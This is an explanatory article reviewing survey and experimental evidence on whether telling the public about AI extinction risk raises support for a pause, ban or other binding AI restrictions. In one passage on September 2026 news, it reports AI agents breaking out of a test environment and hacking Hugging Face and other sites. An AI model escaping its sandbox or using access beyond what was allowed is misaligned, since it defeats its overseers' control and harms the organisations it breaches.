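# Does telling the public about AI extinction risk raise support for binding restrictions? The survey and experimental evidence

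## What would show that informing people raises support for restrictions?

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Some surveys also count a permanent loss of human control. The concern is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The argument is that developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour, so they cannot be sure what a trained system will aim at. People might be unable to stop a system far more capable than they are if it aimed at something they did not want. Sceptics doubt that such systems are near, or that they would have any drive to protect themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for extinction or similarly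 severe disempowerment. The gap implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

The best-known public warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), a single sentence that the non-profit published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Pollsters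 have since used the statement as a survey question, but because it proposes no measure, a person can agree with it and still oppose a pause.

Some campaigners want a binding restriction, which goes much further than making the issue a priority. A binding restriction is a legally enforceable limit on developing or releasing AI, such as a mandatory standard, a pause, a ban or a treaty. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers in several countries, seeks an international ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, call basic awareness the "primary bottleneck" to such a ban. They reason that governments rarely take bold positions unprompted but respond to pressure from lawmakers, news coverage, polls and the prospect of elections. They also argue that the public must be aware of extinction risk in particular,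 because people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. They estimate that $50 million a year would give their plan roughly a 10% chance of success. The plan depends on people coming to support a ban once they are informed.

Lawmakers have a more immediate interest in this question. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence outright. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A legislator considering backing the bill would want to know whether voters already held that view or formed it just after hearing the bill described. The "Statement on Superintelligence", as Turning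 Point USA reproduces it, also makes public opinion a condition for lifting a ban, which would stay in place until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

A briefing here means any information that respondents get before they answer, from one sentence about an expert warning to an hour of argument. Between a briefing and a changed law lie several steps, and a researcher can measure any of them:

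1. Hearing of the risk: the person knows that some experts fear extinction.
2. Thinking it likely: the person gives it a probability worth bothering about.
3. Worrying about it.
4. Approving of "regulation", with the content left open.
5. Approving a binding restriction, such as a pause, with its costs at least implied.
6. Acting on that view: writing to a representative, giving money, changing a vote.

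People often expect AI to become powerful without worrying about it, or see a danger without supporting restrictions. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which Noah Wilson cites in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks. Worry had grown by mid-September 2026, when the firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults for Politico. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Another 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

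The word "regulation" is especially ambiguous. The questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate items on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and on how far the respondent agrees that "AI requires regulation". Someone can agree as strongly as possible with the second item while thinking of labels on AI-made pictures, so that answer should not be counted as support for a ban.

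Because these steps are separate, a briefing can change one without changing the next. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, two political scientists, found this with warnings about jobs. In March 2024 they randomly sorted 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no timeline. Their abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that the three warnings taken together raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption.

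One climate study has traced more of the chain. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told a random part of 10,527 people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. They compared this group with a control group, meaning randomly chosen respondents who get no briefing or an unrelated one. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit that lets answers on different scales be compared; 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

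| What the researchers measured | Difference from control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The effect is smaller on outcomes less directly related to what the message said. This is unsurprising, because only some of the people who change their minds at one step go on to the next. If a briefing persuades an extra 10 people in 100 that extinction is likely, a third of those start to worry, and a third of the newly worried come to support a pause, support for the pause rises by about one percentage point. The climate result does not transfer directly to AI, since most people have heard about climate change for decades,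 and the message corrected misperceptions most among those least familiar with it. A less familiar warning may therefore have a larger effect. But the researchers found weak evidence against a larger rise in support for public action among less-informed people, and that support is the outcome that matters to a campaign for restrictions.

Policy views do sometimes change. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, which changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. It did not change some of their intentions for themselves. Information about a person's own job may change policy views when a general forecast cannot, but the two job studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

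### What each kind of study can prove

The easiest evidence to collect is a single poll that opens with information, or that describes a bill and asks for a verdict. It shows how many people accept a proposal when it is presented in those words, but not how they would have answered without them. Comparing it with a different poll does not help much. Data for Progress found 20 points more support for the Sanders and Casar bill than Politico found for a pause, in polls taken days apart. But Data for Progress described a specific bill to likely voters, while Politico asked all adults to choose between pausing and continuing, and no one can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

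A better design randomly assigns each half of the sample a different version of a question. The survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) had one question on pausing AI development that presented supporters' arguments and another that presented critics' arguments. With random assignment, the difference in support between the halves measures the effect of the wording, but it doesn't show how either version compares with a question that contains no arguments. If support is 10 points higher among people who read the supporters' arguments, those arguments may have raised it by 10 points, or the critics' arguments may have lowered it by 10.

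A before-and-after study asks the same people the same question before and after a briefing. Kestin and Soares did this at a public talk at Harvard University, where 89 people answered both times and the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 70%. Each person serves as their own comparison, so fixed traits such as age or party cannot explain the change. But people may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question or know what the speaker hopes for, and those who leave early are not counted. The audience also chose to come. The questionnaire did not ask about a pause or a ban, so the result bears only on whether people think extinction is likely and give it priority, not on whether they support restrictions.

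An experiment with a control group deals with most of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this design in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with a control group that saw no headlines. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the briefed and unbriefed groups should match, on average, in everything except the briefing. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the briefing caused the difference. The result is still an average effect of one text on one sample, usually measured minutes later.

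Random assignment alone cannot show whether informing people raises support if everyone gets a briefing. Wilson's post reports a pilot study in which he randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four texts on catastrophic AI risk. He found no statistically significant difference between the texts, but because every participant read one, he could not tell whether any of them had more effect than reading nothing.

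### Why a link between knowledge and support is not enough

Many surveys measure knowledge or concern alongside policy views and look for a link. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the US to test whether perceived risk and trust predicted support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. Such analyses help show who supports restrictions, but they are weak evidence about how a briefing would affect support.

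Suppose people who have read about extinction risk support a pause more often than people who have not. Reading may have persuaded them. Or they may have already disliked AI companies and looked for articles that supported their view. Or a general distrust of large corporations, for example, may have led them both to read about the risk and to support a pause. In the last two cases, informing more people might not raise support for a pause.

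Većkalov and colleagues note that people who underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change are less likely to support public action. But when the researchers corrected the underestimate in thousands of people, support for action barely differed from the control group's.

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that learning of expert agreement first changes people's own beliefs, which then raise their support for policy. On this view, a message with a tiny direct effect on support can still have a real indirect effect, and some studies, mostly American, do report indirect effects. But these experiments randomise only the message, not the beliefs, so estimates of the later steps, from beliefs to support, again rely on correlation. Comparing support for a ban between briefed and unbriefed people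 is a safer test of whether briefings raise it.

### How many people a study needs

Take 600 people without a briefing, of whom 50% back a pause, and 600 with one, of whom 56% do. The difference is 6 points. To see how far chance alone could have produced it, compute its standard error, the typical size of the random wobble in such a difference:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 600 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 600) ≈ 0.029, or about 2.9 points.

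The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.4 to 11.6 points. The briefing probably raised support, but the effect may have been almost nothing or enough to turn a divided public into a clear majority. If the true effect were 6 points, an experiment with 1,200 people would detect it only about 55% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which here takes about 1,080 people in each group. Detecting the one-point rise in the earlier arithmetic would take about 39,000 in each.

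By the same formula, only large differences are statistically significant in small studies. With 40 participants split into two groups of 20 and opinion divided nearly evenly, the difference would have to be about 31 points for the confidence interval to exclude zero. With 90 participants, the threshold is about 21 points. If the true effect is 6 points, any statistically significant rise in a 90-person experiment overstates it more than threefold.

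Asking the same 90 people twice gives a far more precise estimate for the number of people surveyed, because only those who switch add to the uncertainty. If seven switch to backing a pause and two switch away, the net gain is 5.6 points and the interval runs from roughly −1 to 12, nearly as narrow as in the 1,200-person experiment. The narrower interval gives a better estimate of how much the answers changed, but it doesn't make the cause any clearer.

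Sample size also matters when interpreting null results. Menon and Zhang's four groups, if equal, held about 610 people each, so their null result on policy doesn't rule out a shift of a few points. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a test of short readings on AI experts. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show whether the readings had an effect.

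### Demand effects, ceilings and salience

A larger sample does not reduce a demand effect, a change in answers that occurs because respondents guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who has just read a page on why AI might kill everyone, and is then asked whether AI needs stricter laws, can tell which answer the researcher would like. Wilson's pilot was very vulnerable to this because he asked participants directly how the reading had affected their concern and their support for regulation; 79% reported more concern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, which anonymous polling reduces but does not eliminate. A control group only partly solves the problem, because its members have not read the page and so have less basis for guessing what the researcher wants.

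A ceiling effect can instead make a persuasive briefing look useless, because support has little room to rise when most respondents already agree. Before the Harvard talk, 93% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, so the share could rise by at most 7 points. It reached 96%. The share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%, a change that a yes-or-no question would have missed. National polls have the same problem with mild proposals. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, so a briefing could raise support by at most 14 points. An effect would be easier to detect with a question about a pause, where opinion is closer to evenly split.

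Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, which is separate from their opinion on it. A voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and then choose a candidate based on rent and health care. Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need 7 to 10 exposures to a message just to remember it, and they hope that further exposures will lead people to raise the subject unprompted or change their vote. A questionnaire given a few minutes after a single text cannot test whether this happens. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* does count actions. It lists more than 160,000 messages from constituents to US and UK lawmakers, and says that about half of the UK lawmakers the campaign briefs go on to support it. Those figures have no control group, and a lawmaker who accepts a meeting about extinction may already be inclined to support the campaign.

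## How has opinion moved as the warnings became news?

Between late 2022 and the autumn of 2026, the news gave the public much the same information that researchers put in their briefings. Scientists and company heads warned of extinction, the press repeated the warnings, and by September 2026 heads of government were arguing about them. If this information raises support for restrictions, polls from those years should show some movement. News coverage has an advantage over a questionnaire because people saw the warnings many times in their ordinary reading, but it reached nearly everyone, so there is no control group.

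### How many people think of AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make such risks better known, began a series of surveys in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out. Participants list three events, the most probable first, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" does not count. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a sample of 300 US adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

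| Survey | Share who listed AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4 to 10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8 to 16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11 to 19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19 to 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 29 to 39% |

The intervals account only for sampling error. Chance cannot explain the rise from 7% to 34%, but it could easily explain the step from 12% to 15%. The Observatory also believes that awareness is now rising faster. The share grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. With samples of 300, the difference between those rates has a margin of error of about 1.1 points a month, so the acceleration may not be real. The Observatory calls the acceleration speculative because it has so few surveys.

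The paper also says the 34% is not very meaningful by itself, because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. Careless answers affect the trend less, as long as people were about as careless in 2022 as in 2026. The sample is a bigger problem for the claim about "the US public", because people who do paid studies online are not a random selection of Americans and may have come across AI sooner than most.

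Question wording also greatly affects the results. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked 805 Americans by telephone about AI as an existential threat, and 55% were worried, according to a list of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. A month earlier, only 7% of the Observatory's participants had thought of AI unprompted. The samples differ, but most of the gap must arise because Monmouth named the danger and the Observatory did not. The Observatory's series is therefore closer to a measure of salience than of opinion. Someone who starts listing AI in 2026 might have said yes to Monmouth's question in 2023.

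It is less clear how this affects support for binding restrictions. The Observatory reports that people who list AI often support a government-mandated pause, as do some of those who don't, but it doesn't show how that support has changed over time. When awareness was at 24%, Otto, who posted the results, still thought a majority was unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction, as opposed to job losses.

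### The warnings of 2023

The CAIS statement of May 2023 was an earlier burst of publicity, and YouGov asked Americans the same question before and after it. On April 3, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 27% were somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). On November 20, the shares among 1,989 adults were 18% and 25%, so the total went from 46% to 43%. The statement may have had an effect in its first weeks, but there was no visible increase in worry about extinction half a year later. An open letter in March had already called for a six-month pause, so the April figure may include some effect of that letter.

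YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden jump, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons who see AI as a top threat to human survival, and mentions both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement as background. But in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Those shares had barely changed since the firm last asked, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. The earlier rise was in answers to a question about extinction. Campaigners who want voters to connect AI policy with survival need more people to think of extinction when the subject is AI, and the publicity of 2023 does not seem to have produced that change.

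Many people also agreed with the warning before the Center for AI Safety issued it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,819 US adults, conducted May 18 to 22, 2023, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. A Reuters/Ipsos poll released a week earlier found that about 6 in 10 saw a threat, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023).

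### What people heard in September 2026

The news became more concrete in 2026. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents from major companies also breached the websites of other firms, research institutions and several government agencies (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

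In early September a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models, as did Altman and Elon Musk. OpenAI then cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

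Politicians took sides almost at once. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Trump's former adviser David Sacks also played down the danger. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, sided with those calling for a pause. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to study a mandatory off switch for the most advanced models, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. So within about three weeks Americans heard a warning from insiders, learned of real break-ins and found out what their own party's leaders thought, three influences that an experimenter would try hard to separate.

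### The same question, before and after

Comparing different pollsters' figures is a poor way to measure how opinion changed here. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Read as a trend, these figures would mean that people became less worried after a summer of break-ins and a month of extinction warnings, which is hard to believe.

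Comparing two polls can mislead even when the same company ran both. In September, Ipsos found for Reuters that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. In Ipsos's October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 18-point difference does not mean that opinion soured that much in a few weeks, because almost everyone took a side in October and only half did in September.

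The useful comparison is between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls. The negative share rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March, but a 3-point rise is small. The September poll, which ended on the 20th, had 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about as large, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −1 to 7 points.

By then 69% of respondents had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If the whole rise was real and came from this group, a net change of about 4% of them would account for it. August was also a poor baseline because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the 36% already included anyone the attack had alarmed by then.

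The Straits Times also reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. This is closer to a policy, but it does not specify who would slow development or whether a law would require it. The 55% is a single measurement taken after the news broke, so it cannot show whether opinion changed.

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March 2026. It polled another 1,202 from September 24 to 27, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The September release compares results with March on only one question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% in March to 53% in September. Combining the two published margins of error gives an interval of about −7 to +3 points for the change, so the news of those six months is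 unlikely to have raised this figure by more than 3 points.

The rise had come earlier, with the share expecting more harm going from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of US adults who believe AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to nearly 4 in 10 by July 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Extinction warnings may have contributed, but worry about work is at least as good an explanation. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

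Quinnipiac's other questions differ too much to show a trend. In March, 80% were very or somewhat concerned "about AI", which covers everything from cheating at school to unemployment. In September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These figures don't show that concern fell. Nor do they show that fear of extinction has risen from 54% in 2023, because the older question made people choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it.

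September's warnings may have changed minds about extinction in a way the repeated questions didn't capture. A person can become convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect AI to be useful at home next year. The flat result is evidence against a general shift in opinion, but much weaker evidence about whether fear of extinction changed.

### Risk and a pause in six countries

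In the US part of Public First's poll for Politico, conducted from September 13 to 15, 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Respondents also had to choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing it, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, the figures were 60% and 44%.

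Public First also polled Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany, for a total of 12,407 adults. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and in four of the six the share was close to two-thirds. Support for a pause was 50.8% in the UK, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the US and 45.1% in Germany. These exact shares come from 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian article that mislabels them as perceived risk, but they match the figures Digi24 gives for a pause.

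The similarity between countries suggests that American party politics doesn't explain why support for a pause is near half, since Germans and Canadians have no particular reason to take their view of AI from Trump or Harris. But Public First also asked only once, while the warnings were in the news, and its question didn't mention a treaty, penalties or enforcement.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, attributes the results to an ordinary panic about new technology. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He thinks most people have heard frightening stories about AI without feeling its benefits, and that their fear will ease as they gain experience with it. If he is right, support for a pause should shrink as more people use the technology.

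American data do not fit that prediction well so far. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Knowledge may not be the cause, since worried people also read more. But this pattern would be unlikely if people were worried only because AI was unfamiliar to them.

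### What else could have moved the numbers

The clearest change in concern about extinction has been among US liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the US were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same break-ins and resignations, so if information were enough to change minds, concern among conservatives should have risen at least a little.

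There are several possible reasons why they did not. Conservatives may have seen less of the news, or trusted it less. Liberals may have become more afraid of a dangerous technology once a president they opposed was in charge of it. Or people on both sides may have followed politicians' views, so that Trump's dismissals offset the effect of the warnings on conservatives. In that case, the small overall changes would hide a larger effect of the warnings. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and because they cover only 2023 and 2026, they do not show when liberals began to move.

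Shortly before September, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center still found remarkably little polarisation over AI. Political scientist Matt Levendusky, who works there, described the public as "waiting to see what politicians will do". Politicians have since acted, and in the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. There is no earlier result for the same question, so it is unclear how much of that gap is new.

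Incidents, as well as warnings, may have changed people's minds. The Observatory's largest rise came before September, and its author suspects that faster progress in AI and that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents caused it. Reading that AI agents broke into a company may persuade people more than any expert's forecast. If so, campaigners cannot control when such events happen, and a rise in awareness during 2026 would be weak evidence of what a leaflet or video could do in a year with fewer incidents.

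Many people also favour a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the October ABC News and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but 33% saw a high risk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people in September which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries most about job losses, including his own. He also mentions the film *Terminator*, which introduced people to the idea of machines turning on humans long before AI companies raised it.

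Even so, support for slowing down is broad. In September, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But very few people want AI stopped completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some supporters of a pause or slowdown would have given the same answer a year or two earlier. A YouGov survey in December, at least nine months before the September warnings, found that 75% of British adults were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, which left little room for later news to raise the share.

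Pollsters could narrow this down without running an experiment. If a big announcement comes while a survey is under way, they can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. They can also interview the same people again and check whether those who followed the news changed their views more than those who didn't, though people who choose to follow the news may differ in other ways. The newest polls, from late September and October, do neither, and most of their questions are new. Whether the September news changed opinion on a pause will become clearer only if Public First or Ipsos repeats its questions word for word after the coverage has died down.

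## Do people change their views after one article, video or talk?

Before-and-after studies isolate the effect of a warning better than national polls do, because little else can change people's answers in the short time between the two surveys. Researchers have tested extinction warnings this way since late 2022, and on average participants rated the risk higher afterwards. Only the Existential Risk Observatory also asked about a binding restriction. Support for it rose but stayed well below half.

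### Ten news items in two countries

Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study for the Existential Risk Observatory in December 2022. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website, split them into ten groups of 50, and showed each group a different item. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists seven items in English: a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, and articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles.

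Before and after the item, participants listed three likely causes of extinction, as in the Observatory's awareness series. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they listed AI only the second time, or ranked it higher than before. By that measure, 40% became more aware on average, from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

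The awareness figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who has just read that AI might destroy humanity only has to remember the article to write "AI" on a list. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which cites the Observatory's paper, points out that the choice between free recall and asking people to rate a named risk depends on the research question. Free recall can show whether people think of AI unprompted, but these participants had just read an article about it.

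The scoring also counted rises in people's estimates but treated falls as no change, as Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on Otto's post. If careless answering led 15% of participants to give a higher answer the second time and another 15% to give a lower one, the study would report that 15% had become more aware, although nothing had changed overall. Otto replied that the full paper also compares average changes. The increase of 6.8 points in the average estimated probability is better evidence, because falls cancel rises in an average.

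Some items probably did work better than others. If all ten had been equally effective, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 21 points between the best and worst groups of 50, but the actual gap was 38. The reason for the difference is less clear. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, thought the CNN clip did well because of Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN clip is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Each item had its own speaker, length and argument, so the comparison can show which item did best but not why.

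Georgiadis also reported widespread support for government regulation among participants who had become more aware. They may already have favoured regulation, so this doesn't show that support rose. Support for military involvement in AI development did not increase, so alarmed participants were not endorsing every government role.

### A pause, before and after the news

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time participants also rated, from 0 to 10, their concern and how likely they were to vote in a referendum on temporarily halting the training of AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The table shows how the answers changed, with ranges where the Observatory gives only an item's rank.

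| Item | Share more aware | Estimated chance of extinction, in points | Concern, 0 to 10 | Likelihood of voting, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy | 30 to 48% | about +4 | +1.3 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
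| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

Barten works at the Observatory, so the organisation was testing one of its own articles. The article did not do especially well, which is weak evidence that the researchers were neutral.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants who saw the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time items said they had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the outlets carried different stories. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN had an AI researcher explaining why experiments must stop. To test the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

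In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, participants could answer yes, no or maybe when asked whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

| Answer | Laboratories should pause: before | After | Government should impose it: before | After |
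|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 39% | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

A moratorium imposed by the government would be a binding restriction, so the 13-point rise in support for it is the most relevant result here. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If a quarter of the 350 participants switched to or from "yes", the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 8 to 18 points. (The moratorium post gives the number of participants as 300, but seven groups of 50 make 350, as the companion post has it.)

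Among participants who wanted laboratories to pause voluntarily, support for a government moratorium also rose, from 70% before the briefing to 80% afterwards. This implies that the share of all participants who wanted both rose from roughly 17% to 31%, which accounts for the whole rise in support for government action. Hardly anyone came to support a government moratorium without also wanting laboratories to pause voluntarily.

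Right after reading or watching a warning, 35% of people said yes to a government moratorium. The Observatory emphasises the 69% who answered yes or maybe, but "maybe" answers should not be counted as support.

A bigger problem is that several of the items argued for a pause. Their titles include the phrases "must be paused" (CNN, on AI experiments), "needs a six-month pause" (CNBC, on AI) and "Shut It Down" (Yudkowsky). After each of the CNN and CNBC items, 54% of participants wanted laboratories to pause, the highest share in the study. Support for a government moratorium was also highest after those two, at 44% and 52%. With 50 people per group, each of these figures could be off by about 14 points, but the pattern is what we would expect if participants had simply accepted the speaker's proposal. In a Fox News survey, the share answering yes fell.

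In the study, support rose after people heard a warning, often together with a recommendation to pause, so the results can't show how much the warning would have done alone. That may not matter to campaigners, who usually offer both, but it weakens the claim that people will come to support restrictions once they know about the risk.

The referendum question is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because it covered only whether people would vote, not how they would vote. Someone who thinks a moratorium would be a disaster also has a good reason to vote.

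### What Wilson's 79% measures

Noah Wilson's pilot seems to show much larger effects in about three minutes. His *Effective AI Outreach* compares advanced AI to an adult whom an eight-year-old hires to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can't tell which applicants are honest and which are good at seeming honest. After reading this, 52% of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

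Those percentages come from 25 people. Wilson split his 100 participants evenly among four texts, and 20 of them were friends and family he had recruited to check that the surveys worked. The 95% interval for the 52% runs from about 32% to 72%, and it doesn't account for the possibility that friends and family may have answered more favorably. Wilson's test was informal, as was the "casual little survey" of reactions to arguments about AI risk described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024).

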